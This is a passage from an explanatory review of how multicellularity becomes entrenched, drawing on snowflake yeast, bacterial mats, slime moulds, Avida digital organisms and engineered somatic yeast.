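In the original experiment, the clusters soon evolved a higher rate of apoptosis, or programmed cell death, and populations under stronger selection for fast settling evolved more of it. This was unexpected, because the death of a cell can break a cluster into pieces that sink more slowly.

In *Geometry shapes evolution of early multicellularity*, Libby, Ratcliff and colleagues (2014) looked for the reason in the shape of the cluster. If every cell divides at each step, a cluster has 2ⁿ cells after *n* steps, but the space near its centre stays the same. A sphere that reaches *k* links outwards from the founding cell has room for at most (1 + 2*k*)³ cells. By the twelfth step, nearly 1,600 cells would lie within five links of the founder, where at most 1,331 can fit. Under the microscope, researchers see roughly three or four attachments per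 cell. If a cell could hold no more than that, many cells would have to stop dividing well before the twelfth step.

A cell's death can free its neighbours from these limits. When one of the dead cell's links breaks, a branch comes off, and cells on either side of the break may have room to divide again. In simulations of 21 rounds of division, populations with more cell death therefore ended up with more living cells. Death probabilities of 1–10% did best across a wide range of conditions, including some in which the minimum size for a cluster to survive was as high as about 10,000 cells. The lowest death rates did best only when clusters had to be close to the largest possible size to survive.

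The size of the piece that breaks off also depends on which cell dies. In a cluster of 1,024 cells, half are newly formed cells at the tips of branches, so a random death usually removes only the dead cell. The average piece contains about five cells. If the founding cell dies instead, the average piece contains about 100 cells, or about 340 if larger branches put more strain on their links. The last figure is a third of the cluster, within the observed range of 20–40%. In the full simulations, however, the most successful types produced propagules of less than 10% of the parent's size, so the model does not reproduce this part of the life cycle well. It also assumes plentiful food, which allows new cells to replace the dead ones.

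Libby and colleagues argued that a cell that left its cluster with this high death rate would do badly against cells that had never lived in groups. But whether a population of clusters reverts depends on how a revertant fares against its first competitors, its own clustered relatives, which have the same tendency to die. Cell death therefore protects clusters against reversion only if they gain something from it that a solitary cell does not, such as space for new growth.

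The rate of cell death also matters. A solitary cell with a 1% chance of dying at each division loses only about 1% of its offspring per generation, which would do little to offset an advantage of 10% or 20%. A death rate of 10% could offset the whole advantage in liquid, provided that clusters gained enough from cell death to make up for their own losses.

Duran-Nebreda and Solé raised a more basic objection in 2015. Their simulations suggested that cells in large clusters might die because toxic waste builds up around them. If so, a cell that left the cluster would escape the waste and its death rate would fall, so cell death could not be a ratchet.

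Pentz, Taylor and Ratcliff (2015), in *Apoptosis in snowflake yeast*, tested this by putting the ancestral version of ACE2 back into clustered yeast with high death rates. The cells then separated from their daughters and lived singly, but they still died at a similar rate, so neither waste nor starvation inside the cluster could be the cause. Pentz and colleagues also found that larger clusters tend to contain a greater share of old cells, which may explain why death is more common in a strain's larger clusters.

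This answers the objection about waste and confirms that a cell keeps the high death rate when it leaves the group. It does not show that clusters benefit from the deaths. The mutations responsible might have spread because of another effect, and later descriptions of snowflake yeast attribute the breaking of clusters to physical strain. The competition test proposed with the 2016 model could settle this. The reversal experiment already suggests that any such ratchet is weak. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano describe their clusters as reproducing with the help of increased cell death, yet single cells still replaced those clusters on plates within weeks.

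### Clusters without a disadvantage

In some conditions, group life may not have the disadvantage that later mutations must overcome in the ratcheting model. In *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity*, Ducrocq, Laporte and Daignan-Fornier (2026) mixed clustered and single-celled yeast that differed only in whether they had a working ACE2 gene. Every two days, after the mixture had used up its food, they diluted it 1,000-fold in fresh medium.

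The proportions of the two forms did not change measurably in more than 100 generations. A 10% disadvantage for the clusters would have left about 1,000 single cells for every cluster by then. Even a 1% disadvantage would have reduced the clusters from half of the mixture to about a third.

The clustered form did take over when both competitors lacked CLN3, a gene that helps cells begin a new round of division. Yeast without CLN3 is slow to resume growth after starvation, and losing ACE2 partly corrects this. ACE2's protein normally reduces the activity of another gene, KSS1. Without that protein, KSS1 becomes more active and increases the activity of CLN1, which can partly replace CLN3. When Ducrocq and colleagues deleted KSS1 as well, the benefit of losing ACE2 disappeared.

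Living in a cluster did not contribute to this success. Ducrocq and colleagues made clusters by removing five of the enzymes that separate cells while leaving ACE2 intact, and these clusters had no advantage. They also used ultrasound to break up clusters that lacked ACE2 and CLN3. The resulting single cells still resumed growth faster than single cells with a working ACE2. When they kept the mixed cultures growing continuously for 94 hours, so that no cell had to restart growth, neither form gained on the other.

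Ducrocq and colleagues call multicellularity here a "passenger phenotype", a trait that spreads because the mutation behind it has some other benefit. A version of the AMN1 gene found in non-laboratory yeast had the same effects, and it leads to the breakdown of the ACE2 protein. It is unknown whether multicellularity has ever spread as a passenger in nature. One of the article's reviewers called yeast with deleted cell-cycle genes a "somewhat artificial" system, and Ducrocq and colleagues agreed.

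The absence of a disadvantage does not contradict the costs that Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano measured, because the experiments differed in several ways:

| | Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano, plates | Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano, liquid | Ducrocq and colleagues, liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered yeast | Evolved for 60 days under settling selection | Evolved for 60 days under settling selection | Engineered by deleting ACE2 |
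| Medium | Rich | Rich | Minimal, with added nutrients |
| Dilution | 200-fold every day | 200-fold every day | 1,000-fold every two days |
| Disadvantage of clusters | About 20% | About 10% | None detected |

The evolved clusters carried mutations besides the one that caused clustering, and some of these may have slowed the clusters' growth when settling no longer mattered. The two studies also used different strains of yeast. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause of the difference remains unknown.

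Ratcheting would be most likely where clustering does not reduce fitness. In the 2016 model, the first ratcheting mutation would then be enough to put revertants at a disadvantage. Clusters could also persist for a long time before such a mutation arose, because selection would not favour single cells.

The interaction with CLN3 suggests another way a cluster could become entrenched. If a clustered yeast without CLN3 regained a working copy of ACE2, its cells would separate, but they would again be slow to resume growth after each food shortage, so selection would act against them. The disadvantage would come from regaining the gene, not from living alone, so a mutation that restored the cell-separating enzymes in some other way would avoid it.

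### After thousands of generations

Sixty days is a short time for ratcheting mutations to accumulate. In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023), Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues report on the first 600 days, or about 3,000 generations, of a much longer experiment that began in 2018. They deleted ACE2 from a single-celled strain and started 15 populations, which they selected daily for fast settling. Five populations could not use oxygen, five depended on it, and five could grow with or without it.

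The populations that could not use oxygen changed the most. Their average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000 and became visible to the naked eye. In the other populations, clusters remained microscopic because only the outer cells of a large cluster can get oxygen when it is scarce.

The large clusters are strong mainly because of the shape of their cells, which evolved from nearly round to almost three times as long as they were wide. At first, this reduced the pressure inside the cluster. Later, the long branches became entangled, so a cluster could hold together even after some of the links between cells broke. The clusters started out weaker than gelatin and became about as tough as wood. Bozdag and colleagues also found mutations in genes that affect the width of the connection between mother and daughter cells. In one strain, the cross-section of this connection had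 more than doubled.

These traits are plausible ratchets because they clearly help clusters under settling selection and might hinder a cell living alone. Bozdag and colleagues compared the evolved clusters with the original clusters, which shows how much the group had improved, but they did not test how well the evolved cells would do alone.

In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the populations to day 1,000, or about 5,000 generations. All ten doubled their genomes, from two copies of each chromosome to four. Cells with four copies are larger and longer, and they form larger clusters. These cells were dominant by day 50 and remained so for the next 950 days, even though laboratory yeast with doubled genomes usually goes back to two copies within a few hundred generations.

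To test whether the genome doubling was permanent, Tong and colleagues took one strain from each population at day 1,000 and grew four new populations from each strain on agar plates. They chose plates because Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano had shown that these favour smaller groups. After 70 days, or about 500 generations, most of the 40 populations had evolved smaller clusters. Twenty-two of them had lost some of their extra DNA, and nine had returned to roughly the original amount.

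The large size of the clusters was also easy to lose. Tong and colleagues isolated 25 variants that had spontaneously stopped forming visible clusters. In 24 of them, the number of copies had changed for some chromosomes, usually only one or two. The variants still formed microscopic clusters, so they had lost the recently evolved large size but not multicellularity. Selection had maintained both the doubled genome and the large size for hundreds of days, even though neither had become hard to reverse.

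The plate experiment appears to be the closest anyone has come to testing how readily these strains become single-celled again, but Tong and colleagues concentrated on DNA content and do not say in the main text whether any population did so. The smaller clusters do not show that reversion had become harder, even though the 60-day strains had mostly turned into single cells within 17 days on similar plates. The long-term populations began with ACE2 completely deleted, so no mutation could repair it, and their cells would need another way to separate. Bozdag and colleagues created this obstacle when they set up the experiment, so it is not a result of later evolution.

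Restoring ACE2, as Pentz and colleagues did in earlier strains, would remove the obstacle. Researchers could restore it in samples frozen on different days of the experiment and let the resulting single cells compete with clusters from the same day, on plates and in liquid without settling selection. If ratcheting mutations have been accumulating, the single cells should have a smaller advantage in the later samples.

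## Bacterial mats and slime moulds: life cycles that keep the single cell

Snowflake yeast can reproduce without a single-celled stage, so a cell that separates from its cluster and lives alone has left the normal life cycle. In some other simple organisms, groups regularly produce cells that live alone for a time and then found new groups. In these life cycles, a mutation that handicaps solitary cells does harm in every generation, which should make type 1 ratcheting much less likely.

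The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey and colleagues study a life cycle of this kind in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a vial of still broth, the bacteria soon use up the oxygen below the surface. Mutants that overproduce cellulose then have an advantage, because the cellulose glues their daughter cells together in a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues explain in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025) that the mutations that cause this overproduction raise the level of a signalling molecule that triggers cellulose production, and that further mutations can lower it again.

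Where the bacteria have no need to reach the surface, making the glue puts mat-formers at a 20% disadvantage, the figure Libby and colleagues cite. At that rate, the descendants of one glue-free mutant among 100,000 mat-formers would match them in number after about 52 generations.

In still broth, glue-free mutants can also spread inside the mat. They benefit from its position without helping to support it, and as their share grows, the mat weakens and may sink. Its cells then lose access to the surface, and new mat-forming mutants have the advantage again. Glue-free cells arise easily, can live alone and can outcompete the mat-formers around them, but they do not permanently replace mats in still broth.

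### Reversion as reproduction

Mats cannot spread to new places by themselves, but glue-free cells can swim. Rainey and Ben Kerr proposed in 2010 that these cells, which destroy a mat from within, could also serve as propagules, the means by which it reproduces. In a pond where each mat is attached to a different reed, if one mat sinks, glue-free cells from another can reach the empty reed, and a mutant among their descendants can form a new mat there.

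Katrin Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose and colleagues tested this in 2014, using glass vials in place of reeds. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues describe the procedure in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity* (2020). Each mat grew from one mat-forming cell. After six days, the researchers moved the glue-free cells to a fresh vial, where new mat-formers had three days to appear. A single cell of the most common mat-forming type then founded the next mat.

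A lineage died out if its mat collapsed early or if either type of cell failed to appear in time, and a copy of a surviving lineage took its place. The experiment had 15 populations of eight mats each and lasted ten generations. Rose and colleagues report that extinctions were frequent, usually because none of the mat's cells had reverted to the glue-free type.

By the end, the evolved mats left more offspring mats than the ancestral ones, although each contained fewer cells. Their cells also switched between the two forms much more readily. One lineage had evolved a simple genetic switch. It had lost the function of *mutS*, a DNA repair gene, so copying errors became more common in runs of the DNA letter G. One such run lies in a gene that controls cellulose production. Gaining or losing a single G disabled the gene and stopped cellulose production, and a later error could restore both.

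Selection had thus made reversion more frequent, the opposite of type 2 ratcheting. In the 2016 ratcheting model, selection favours rare switching because the switching equations describe long growth in conditions that suit groups, whereas these lineages had to change form twice in every generation.

The researchers called the rise in group fitness and fall in cell fitness "fitness decoupling". They measured cell fitness as the number of cells in a mat after six days, but measured group fitness over the whole nine-day cycle. The two could diverge because they covered different periods, which is consistent with the proof by Bourrat and colleagues. A cell that divides more slowly but reliably produces the next stage has higher fitness over several cycles because it leaves more descendants.

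In a parallel treatment, the researchers pooled the glue-free cells from all the surviving mats in a population and used the mixture to start all eight vials of the next stage. After ten generations, mats contained more cells than the ancestral ones but were no better at leaving offspring mats. The ability to change form improved only slightly.

Rose and colleagues explain this partly by a tradeoff. Among 15 ancestral lines, those whose mat-forming cells grew to high densities tended to change form less readily. When cells from different mats competed directly, selection favoured high density. Pooling also made the groups more alike. If one mat produced glue-free cells early, its descendants could dominate the pool and then all eight vials, leaving few differences between groups for selection to act on.

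Doulcier and colleagues continued the experiment with the lineage that had evolved the switch and, for comparison, with a version in which they had disabled the switch by repairing the *mutS* gene. They grew 48 lineages of each type for ten more generations in standard vials, and another 48 of each in vials twice as wide, which require a larger and stronger mat. In the first generation, 40 of 96 mats collapsed in the wide vials, compared with 3 of 96 in the standard ones.

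In standard vials, lineages with the switch seldom died out, and half of the original ones lasted to the end. Lineages without it often failed, and sometimes all eight in a set died at once after several successful generations. Doulcier and colleagues suspect that earlier mutations had used up the available ways of changing form. For example, a cell that changes form by losing a gene's function cannot use that route again. This would be accidental type 2 ratcheting, but it would have killed these lineages because their life cycle required both forms.

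In the wide vials, all the lineages without the switch would have died out by the third generation if a mutation in another DNA repair gene, *mutL*, had not arisen in a single vial. Every lineage alive at the end descended from that vial. The mutation mainly helped glue-free cells become mat-formers again, and reversing it removed most of the improvement.

The lineages with the *mutL* mutation accumulated about 29 mutations per generation, compared with one per generation in lineages that had no switch and grew in standard vials. So many mutations could easily have damaged the abilities a cell needs to live alone. But each lineage had to spend three days as glue-free cells in every generation, so a mutation that made this stage impossible would have ended the lineage. In a group that never produced solitary cells, this selection would not have protected those abilities.

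### Ecological scaffolds

These mats reproduced only because the vials kept them apart and the researchers moved the propagules, removed failed lineages and copied successful ones. Biologists call this an ecological scaffold, an outside condition that makes groups reproduce and compete before they have evolved their own means of doing so. Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Rainey developed the idea in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (2019), and Rainey later applied it to people and AI in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*.

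*Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original model. Cells live in separate patches of food, die when the food runs out, and occasionally disperse to empty patches. Suppose a patch can feed 1,000 cells and dispersal happens 12 hours after one cell arrives. A strain that doubles every hour runs out of food after about ten hours and dies before it can disperse. A strain that doubles every 75 minutes has nearly 800 cells when dispersal happens. Selection between patches then favours slow growth, even though the fast strain would outcompete the slow one in any patch that contained both.

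The patches give groups boundaries and a way to reproduce, even if the cells don't stick together. Bourrat and colleagues suggest that tide pools and the bodies of animals that carry microbes could be natural scaffolds. They accept that real cases are hard to find, because a scaffold is no longer visible once groups have evolved to do without it.

This differs from the origin of snowflake yeast, where links between cells give each cluster a boundary and clusters produce offspring when those links break. Selection for fast settling favoured large clusters, but the clusters could form and reproduce without it. Slow-growing cells in a patch stop being a group as soon as the patch disappears. If they then had to compete in one continuous habitat, the fast-growing strain would probably take over.

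### Whether scaffolded traits survive

Bourrat and colleagues use "endogenization" for the process by which groups become able to persist without their scaffold. For instance, cells in a patch might evolve a sticky matrix that holds them together outside it. In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2024), Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues modelled when a trait that evolved under a scaffold would last.

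In Doulcier and colleagues' model, each patch contains a fixed number of food units. A cell that uses one unit either divides or leaves for another patch. When the food runs out, all the remaining cells die and the patch refills. They first gave each cell a fixed probability of dividing. Each patch size had one best probability, and when the patches changed size, the population evolved towards the new optimum and nothing that had evolved under the scaffold remained.

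They then let cells respond to neighbours. A cell alone in its patch divides with probability θ, while a cell with neighbours divides with probability 1 − θ. At θ = 0.5, neighbours make no difference. At θ = 1, a solitary cell always divides and one of the two cells then leaves, so a patch with 100 units of food produces 50 propagules. This is the highest possible number, because each propagule uses one unit of food for division and one for departure.

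In patches with 100 units, populations that started at θ = 0.5 settled at about 0.41, where cells were slightly more likely to leave when alone. Perfect coordination, at θ = 1, was also stable, but values between the two did worse than either, so small mutations could not take a population from 0.41 to 1. In patches with only 20 units, the intermediate values no longer blocked the way, and the population evolved towards 1. When the patches returned to their original size, coordination persisted if the population had already passed the value that did worst, about 0.66. Populations that had spent too little time in small patches went back to 0.41.

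Doulcier and colleagues also simulated a permanent gradient from rich patches to poor ones. Coordination evolved in the poorer patches, then spread into the rich ones and displaced the original type. Groups could therefore evolve in a small region with suitable conditions and later live far beyond it.

In this model, coordination can persist if coordinated cells do better than both their ancestors and the intermediates. Solitary cells need not become worse than their ancestors, as type 1 ratcheting requires. The stability calculation covers only mutations with small effects, but a single mutation can turn a mat-former into a glue-free cell. Mutants that jumped straight back to the ancestral behaviour would probably still fail in the model, because coordinated cells outcompete the ancestral type even in rich patches. Where the ancestral type is the better competitor, as glue-free *Pseudomonas*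 is away from the surface, the lower fitness of intermediates would give no protection against such a jump.

The model is also a limited test of removing a scaffold. The patches became larger but never disappeared, and cells could not move into occupied ones. Coordinated groups had only one or two cells. More realistic assumptions allowed groups of about four, but the lasting effect tended to vanish as numbers grew. The model shows that a trait can outlast the conditions in which it evolved, but it is weak evidence that large groups could survive without any scaffold.

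The mat experiments kept the vials and transfers throughout, but they suggest what might happen if selection between groups weakened. In standard vials, so few lineages with the switch died at first that successful lineages had little opportunity to replace others. Survival worsened after the third generation. Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues attribute this decline to competition between cells within each lineage, which had become more important than competition between lineages. The traits that made these mats successful had not become entrenched after 13 generations of selection.

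### Slime moulds and the value of remaining facultative

The slime mould *Dictyostelium* alternates between solitary and group life without mutations. Its amoebae live separately in soil and eat bacteria. When food runs out, thousands gather and form a fruiting body, in which some cells die to build a stalk and others become spores. The spores later hatch into amoebae that feed alone again.

Type 1 ratcheting in either direction would be harmful here. If a mutation improved the fruiting body but reduced an amoeba's reproduction by 1% per generation, then after 50 generations of solitary feeding the mutants would fall to about 60% of their original number relative to other amoebae. They would need to produce about 65% more spores per cell to make up the loss, and they would share much of any benefit to the fruiting body with other strains that had joined it. A mutation that sped up feeding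 but prevented spore formation would spread while food lasted, then disappear if the mutants starved.

Type 2 ratcheting would be no better. The group does not feed, so cells that could never leave it would be unable to grow, and an amoeba that could never join a group would lose its best way to survive starvation. *Dictyostelium* has kept both forms because each does something the other cannot. An organism whose groups could feed and produce new groups would have less need for solitary cells.

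Rose and colleagues note that slime moulds have remained relatively simple for millions of years. They suggest this may be partly because cells from different groups compete during the solitary stage, as they did in the team's experiment with pooled cells. Aggregation may also make it harder for selection to act on whole groups. These two explanations are hard to separate in nature because slime moulds have both a long solitary stage and groups of mixed origin.

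### Clonal and clumping yeast

In a model of three life cycles by Ratcliff and colleagues, adding a solitary stage to a clonal life cycle made it harder for ratcheting mutations to spread, and aggregation stopped them from spreading altogether.

Clonal groups without a solitary stage were not generally better at evolving. Mutations beneficial to both cells and groups spread fastest in the alternating clonal cycle, where mutant cells could also benefit from competing directly with other single cells. Without this competition, the strictly multicellular cycle protects ratcheting mutations but also slows the spread of mutations that improve cell growth.

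Ratcliff and colleagues note that animals, land plants, brown algae and the large multicellular fungi all develop clonally and lack a persistent single-celled stage. This pattern fits the model, but modern life cycles may differ from those of the first multicellular groups. Habitat could also explain some of the pattern, because aggregative organisms are more common on land, while clonal multicellularity has evolved more often in water.

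Researchers avoided this problem by comparing the two kinds of group in yeast. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* describes 20 populations of clonal snowflake yeast and 20 of clumping yeast, all from the same single-celled strain. The snowflake yeast lacked ACE2, while the clumping yeast had an active form of FLO1, a gene that makes separate cells stick together. Every day for 24 weeks, the researchers let the yeast grow and then selected for fast settling. Afterwards, they competed one evolved strain from each population against its ancestor.

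| Average change over 24 weeks | Snowflake yeast | Clumping yeast |
|---|---|---|
| Settling speed when grown alone | 1.3 times the ancestor's | 12 times the ancestor's |
| Advantage over the ancestor during growth | 5.5% | 24% |
| Advantage over the ancestor during settling | 28% | 3%, not statistically significant |
| Overall advantage over the ancestor | 7% | 15% |

Clumping yeast became much better at settling, but this hardly helped it compete with its ancestor because evolved and ancestral cells joined the same clumps. Evolved cells were only slightly more likely to stick to one another than expected by chance, so clumps that settled quickly carried ancestral cells down too. In snowflake yeast, each cluster contained only one type, so the type that made better clusters received the whole benefit.

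The results support the part of the argument about clonal groups, since selection on group traits was more effective in snowflake yeast. They are weaker evidence about the solitary stage, because neither kind of yeast had a long period of life as dispersed single cells. The experiment also did not measure ratcheting directly, which would require turning the evolved snowflake yeast back into single cells and testing whether the mutations that had improved settling now slowed their growth. In cluster form, the evolved strains grew slightly faster than their ancestor, so the improvements to the group did not obviously slow cell growth.

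In a control experiment that bears on reversion, the researchers grew five clumping strains for eight weeks without selecting for settling. Growth improved by about 21%, while clumping efficiency fell by 40%. Clumping therefore weakened easily once it stopped being useful. There was no matching control for snowflake yeast, but most of the snowflake populations that Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano kept in shaken liquid were still multicellular after 30 days.

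The comparison also revealed a disadvantage of clonal groups that the three-life-cycle model leaves out. Suppose a new mutant has 100 descendants by the end of the day, groups contain 50 cells each, and 1% of groups survive settling. In clonal yeast, the mutants fill only two groups, and there is a 98% chance that neither survives. If the same cells were scattered among 100 clumps, the chance of losing them all would be about 36%. In the study's simulations, 88% of clonal mutants disappeared even when the mutation made their groups far more likely to survive. Those that lasted beyond the first two rounds of selection spread rapidly.

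Chance losses of this kind would slow type 1 ratcheting, because most mutations that help groups would disappear before selection could make them common. Chance can also let mildly harmful mutations spread. The mutations in the evolved snowflake strains matched the pattern expected without selection, whereas those in clumping yeast showed signs of selection. Over a much longer period, clonal groups might therefore lose genes that only solitary cells need, even if losing them did not benefit the group.

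## Division of labour in digital organisms and engineered yeast

A young snowflake cluster has no specialised cells. Division of labour, in which parts specialise in different tasks, could hold a group together more firmly, because a specialist may lack abilities it needs to live alone. Testing this requires evolving groups with specialised cells and then obtaining revertants from them. Most living organisms evolve too slowly for such an experiment, so several researchers have used evolving computer programs.

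### Programs that copy themselves

A digital organism in the software Avida is a short program that copies itself. Mutations change some of its instructions. Space is limited and each new organism replaces an existing one, so programs that copy themselves faster become more common. An organism can earn resources by performing logic tasks on numbers it takes in, and these resources speed up its reproduction. The task NOT, for example, turns every 0 in a binary number into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. Most tasks need several instructions in the right order, so a lineage usually needs several mutations to gain the ability to perform one, but can lose that ability through a single mutation.

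Evolution in Avida is fast. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* describes early experiments in which populations of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 programs completed a generation within seconds. Avida also avoids a weakness of the 2016 ratcheting model, the assumption that every mutation that helps grouped cells harms solitary ones. Researchers choose the tasks and rewards in Avida, but a mutation's effect depends on the program in which it occurs.

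In 2012, Heather Goldsby and colleagues at Michigan State University used Avida to study the effect of time lost in switching between tasks. According to the university's announcement, *Division of labor offers insight into the evolution of multicellular life* (2012), such losses led groups of digital organisms to divide their tasks, much as a person who changes jobs may lose time travelling or refocusing. Suppose a task takes ten units of time and a switch takes five. An organism that alternates between two tasks completes one every 15 units, while a specialist completes one every ten. Two specialists therefore do 50% more work than two generalists, as long as the group needs both tasks.

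When the researchers tested members of these groups alone, many could no longer function, so they would fail even without competitors. The organisms had not started out as specialists. They lost their independence because they evolved in groups where other members were always present.

### Dirty work and the origin of soma

In a reproductive division of labour, some members of a group do not found new organisms, as with the somatic cells of an animal. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) tested one explanation for it. When cells release energy from food or capture it from light, they also produce reactive forms of oxygen that can damage DNA. If some cells do this "dirty work", others can stay inactive and keep their genomes undamaged for the next generation.

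The experiment's digital world held 400 multicells, organisms that each grew from a single cell to as many as 25. Eight of the nine logic tasks were risky because each time a cell performed one, every instruction in its genome had a small chance of mutating. Once a multicell had gained enough resources, the software picked one of its cells at random to found a new multicell. A cell could exclude itself from this choice by running a particular instruction, and all its daughter cells inherited the exclusion.

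Goldsby and colleagues ran 30 populations at each of several levels of risk. Without risk, few cells excluded themselves from founding new multicells. At a risk of 0.00075 per instruction, about 72% did, or roughly 18 cells in a full multicell, and these cells performed 99% of the risky work. The average excluded cell performed 64 risky tasks, compared with 0.6 for a cell that could still be a founder. Goldsby and colleagues therefore classed the excluded cells as soma and the others as germ cells.

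In a genome of 100 instructions, one risky task at this level of risk causes 0.075 mutations on average. A somatic cell that performs 64 of these tasks accumulates almost five mutations, while only about one germ cell in 23 acquires any. Goldsby and colleagues tested risks up to 100 times greater, at which a single task would cause seven or eight mutations. Few cells could keep working after that, which probably explains why soma became less common again at the highest risk levels.

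Soma evolved in stages. The multicells first divided the work unevenly among cells that could all still found new multicells. This already helped, because the cells that did more work gained resources while some of the others kept their genomes intact. The cells that did more work excluded themselves from reproduction only later. To test whether the first step mattered, Goldsby and colleagues assigned the damage from each task to whichever eligible cell had received the least so far. An uneven division of work then no longer protected any cell's genome, and the share of excluded cells reached only about 6%.

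The cells coordinated their roles mainly by exchanging messages. In 29 of the 30 populations at the 0.00075 level, multicells earned resources less effectively when the researchers disabled the instruction for receiving messages. Disabling the instruction that tells a cell its position had the same effect in 12 of the populations. A cell that relies on messages from its neighbours may behave differently when alone, so coordination could itself put cells that leave the group at a disadvantage.

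A mutation can also undo the division of labour without breaking up the group. If a hard-working cell loses the instruction that excludes it from founding new multicells, it has an advantage over cells in its own multicell that still exclude themselves. But its genome is probably damaged, and the multicell it founds will go on producing damaged founders. Such mutants have little opportunity to spread because each multicell starts from a single cell and goes through few cell divisions.

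### Revertants from groups with and without soma

This experiment began with groups, so it dealt with the origin of soma rather than the return to single cells. Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues (2023) studied reversion in *Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity*, using a version of Avida whose organisms could be single-celled or multicellular. According to the documentation for this software, *AvidaMT*, a cell can reproduce in two ways, which are controlled by different instructions. It can release its daughter to start a new organism, which replaces another in the population, or it can keep the daughter as part of the same body.

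A single-celled organism runs only the instruction that releases its daughter cells. The transition begins when a mutation makes it also keep some of them. A revertant is a descendant that no longer keeps daughters but can still release them. As in the 2014 experiment, cells in a group can also make themselves and their daughters ineligible to found new organisms. These cells can still divide, but only to enlarge the body.

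Conlin and colleagues gave digital organisms a tradeoff between doing productive work and copying their genomes accurately. Multicellular organisms often escaped it by evolving soma. A single-celled organism cannot, because the same cell must do the work and pass on the genome. Single-celled revertants therefore tended to be less fit than the differentiated organisms they came from.

Judging by the 2014 figures, if a cell that reverted to solitary life performed as many risky tasks as a somatic cell before it reproduced, fewer than one in 100 of its offspring would have a genome free of new damage. If it worked as little as a germ cell, it would earn resources very slowly. If it did a moderate amount of work, as its single-celled ancestors presumably did, it would be worse than the multicellular organism at earning resources, avoiding genome damage, or both.

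Revertants may be less fit than their multicellular ancestor because the group improved beyond anything a single cell could match, even if the revertants had not become worse at living alone. Unlike type 1 ratcheting, this would leave revertants as good at living alone as the original single cells, so they could still survive where groups are absent. Comparing revertants with those original cells, as well as with the multicellular ancestor, would distinguish the two explanations.

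Reversion can also become rarer. In *The entrenchment of multicellularity*, a summary of work with Avida and snowflake yeast, Conlin reports that mutations causing reversion changed in both their effect on fitness and their availability. Both changes contributed to entrenchment and could happen within a relatively short time. In Avida, for example, these mutations might become less available if the instruction that keeps daughters in the body gained a second copy that could do the same job, because both copies would then have to change. At the mutation probability of 0.0075 per instruction in the software's sample settings, a single instruction mutates about once in 133 copyings, but both copies mutate in the same copying only about once in 18,000.

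Researchers can study such mutations exhaustively in digital organisms. If a genome has 100 instructions and each could mutate into any of 29 others, only 2,900 single mutations are possible. A researcher could make every one, find those that cause reversion and measure the fitness of each revertant. Repeating this for every ancestor in the lineage would show when reversion first reduced fitness. A yeast genome has about 12 million DNA letters, so some 36 million single-letter changes are possible, and testing them all in living cells would take far more work.

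Experiments in Avida cannot show how often living cells face such a steep tradeoff, because Goldsby and colleagues chose how much damage each task caused. Soma became common only within a certain range of damage. Real cells can also repair DNA or neutralise reactive oxygen, which might let a solitary cell work hard without ruining its genome. The digital experiments show that division of labour can entrench a group when the tradeoff is strong enough, but measurements in living organisms are needed to find where it is that strong.

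### Yeast engineered to produce soma

Wahl and Murray (2016), in *Multicellularity makes somatic differentiation evolutionarily stable*, studied part of the question in living cells, asking why no known single-celled species produces soma. One possible reason is that separate cells exchange nutrients too inefficiently to benefit from producing soma. Wahl and Murray proposed another, that mutants producing no soma would take over any single-celled species that had it.

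Wahl and Murray engineered baker's yeast in which germ cells sometimes changed permanently into somatic cells. The somatic cells released an enzyme that breaks sucrose into sugars other cells can absorb, but they reproduced more slowly under the conditions of the experiment. In some strains the cells separated after division, and in others they stayed attached in clonal clusters. The strains otherwise differed only in whether they produced soma, so Wahl and Murray could test the effects of attachment and soma separately.

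Soma could provide a net benefit even in the strains that lived as single cells, but mutants that produced no soma still took over those populations. In well-mixed liquid, the sugar released by somatic cells reaches mutants and normal cells alike. If a fifth of a normal strain's offspring become soma and leave no lasting descendants, a mutant that receives the same sugar produces 25% more reproducing offspring per generation than the normal strain, however much the sugar helps both.

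The mutants lost in competition with the clusters that produced soma. The cells of a clonal cluster are close relatives, and those nearest to its somatic cells get more of the sugar. A cluster without soma gets only the sugar that drifts away from other clusters. Staying attached thus protected the yeast's division of labour, the reverse of what happened in Avida, where division of labour protected the group.

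If both effects operated in one lineage, reversal would be harder than with either alone. A mutant that left its cluster but kept producing soma would lose its privileged access to the sugar, and mutants without soma could take over among its descendants. A mutant that stopped producing soma while still in a cluster would lose to clusters that had it. Full independence would require both changes, so revertants that could live and compete alone would arise less often. However, the experiment tested only the loss of soma, not whether cells that left the clusters could displace them. Wahl and Murray also engineered the division of labour, so their results concern whether it can last, not how readily it evolves.

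### When soma becomes permanent

Wahl and Murray engineered their yeast so that somatic cells could not turn back into germ cells. In nature, however, many plants and some cnidarians (the group that includes jellyfish and corals) can form reproductive cells from cells that previously served the body. *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation* (Gao, Park and colleagues, 2021) models when a permanent soma would be the better strategy.

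In their model, an organism starts as one germ cell and goes through *n* rounds of division, after which it has 2ⁿ cells. Each germ cell then becomes a new organism, and all somatic cells die. Somatic cells make the organism grow faster, but changing from one role to the other takes time. The length of each round is the product of two factors:

time for the round = (cost of changing roles) × (effect of having soma).

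The first factor is 1 when no cell changes role. If changing role adds half a unit and a fifth of the dividing cells each produce one daughter in the other role, the factor is 1.1, so the round takes 10% longer. The second factor is 1 when there are too few somatic cells to help, and falls to a minimum as their share increases.

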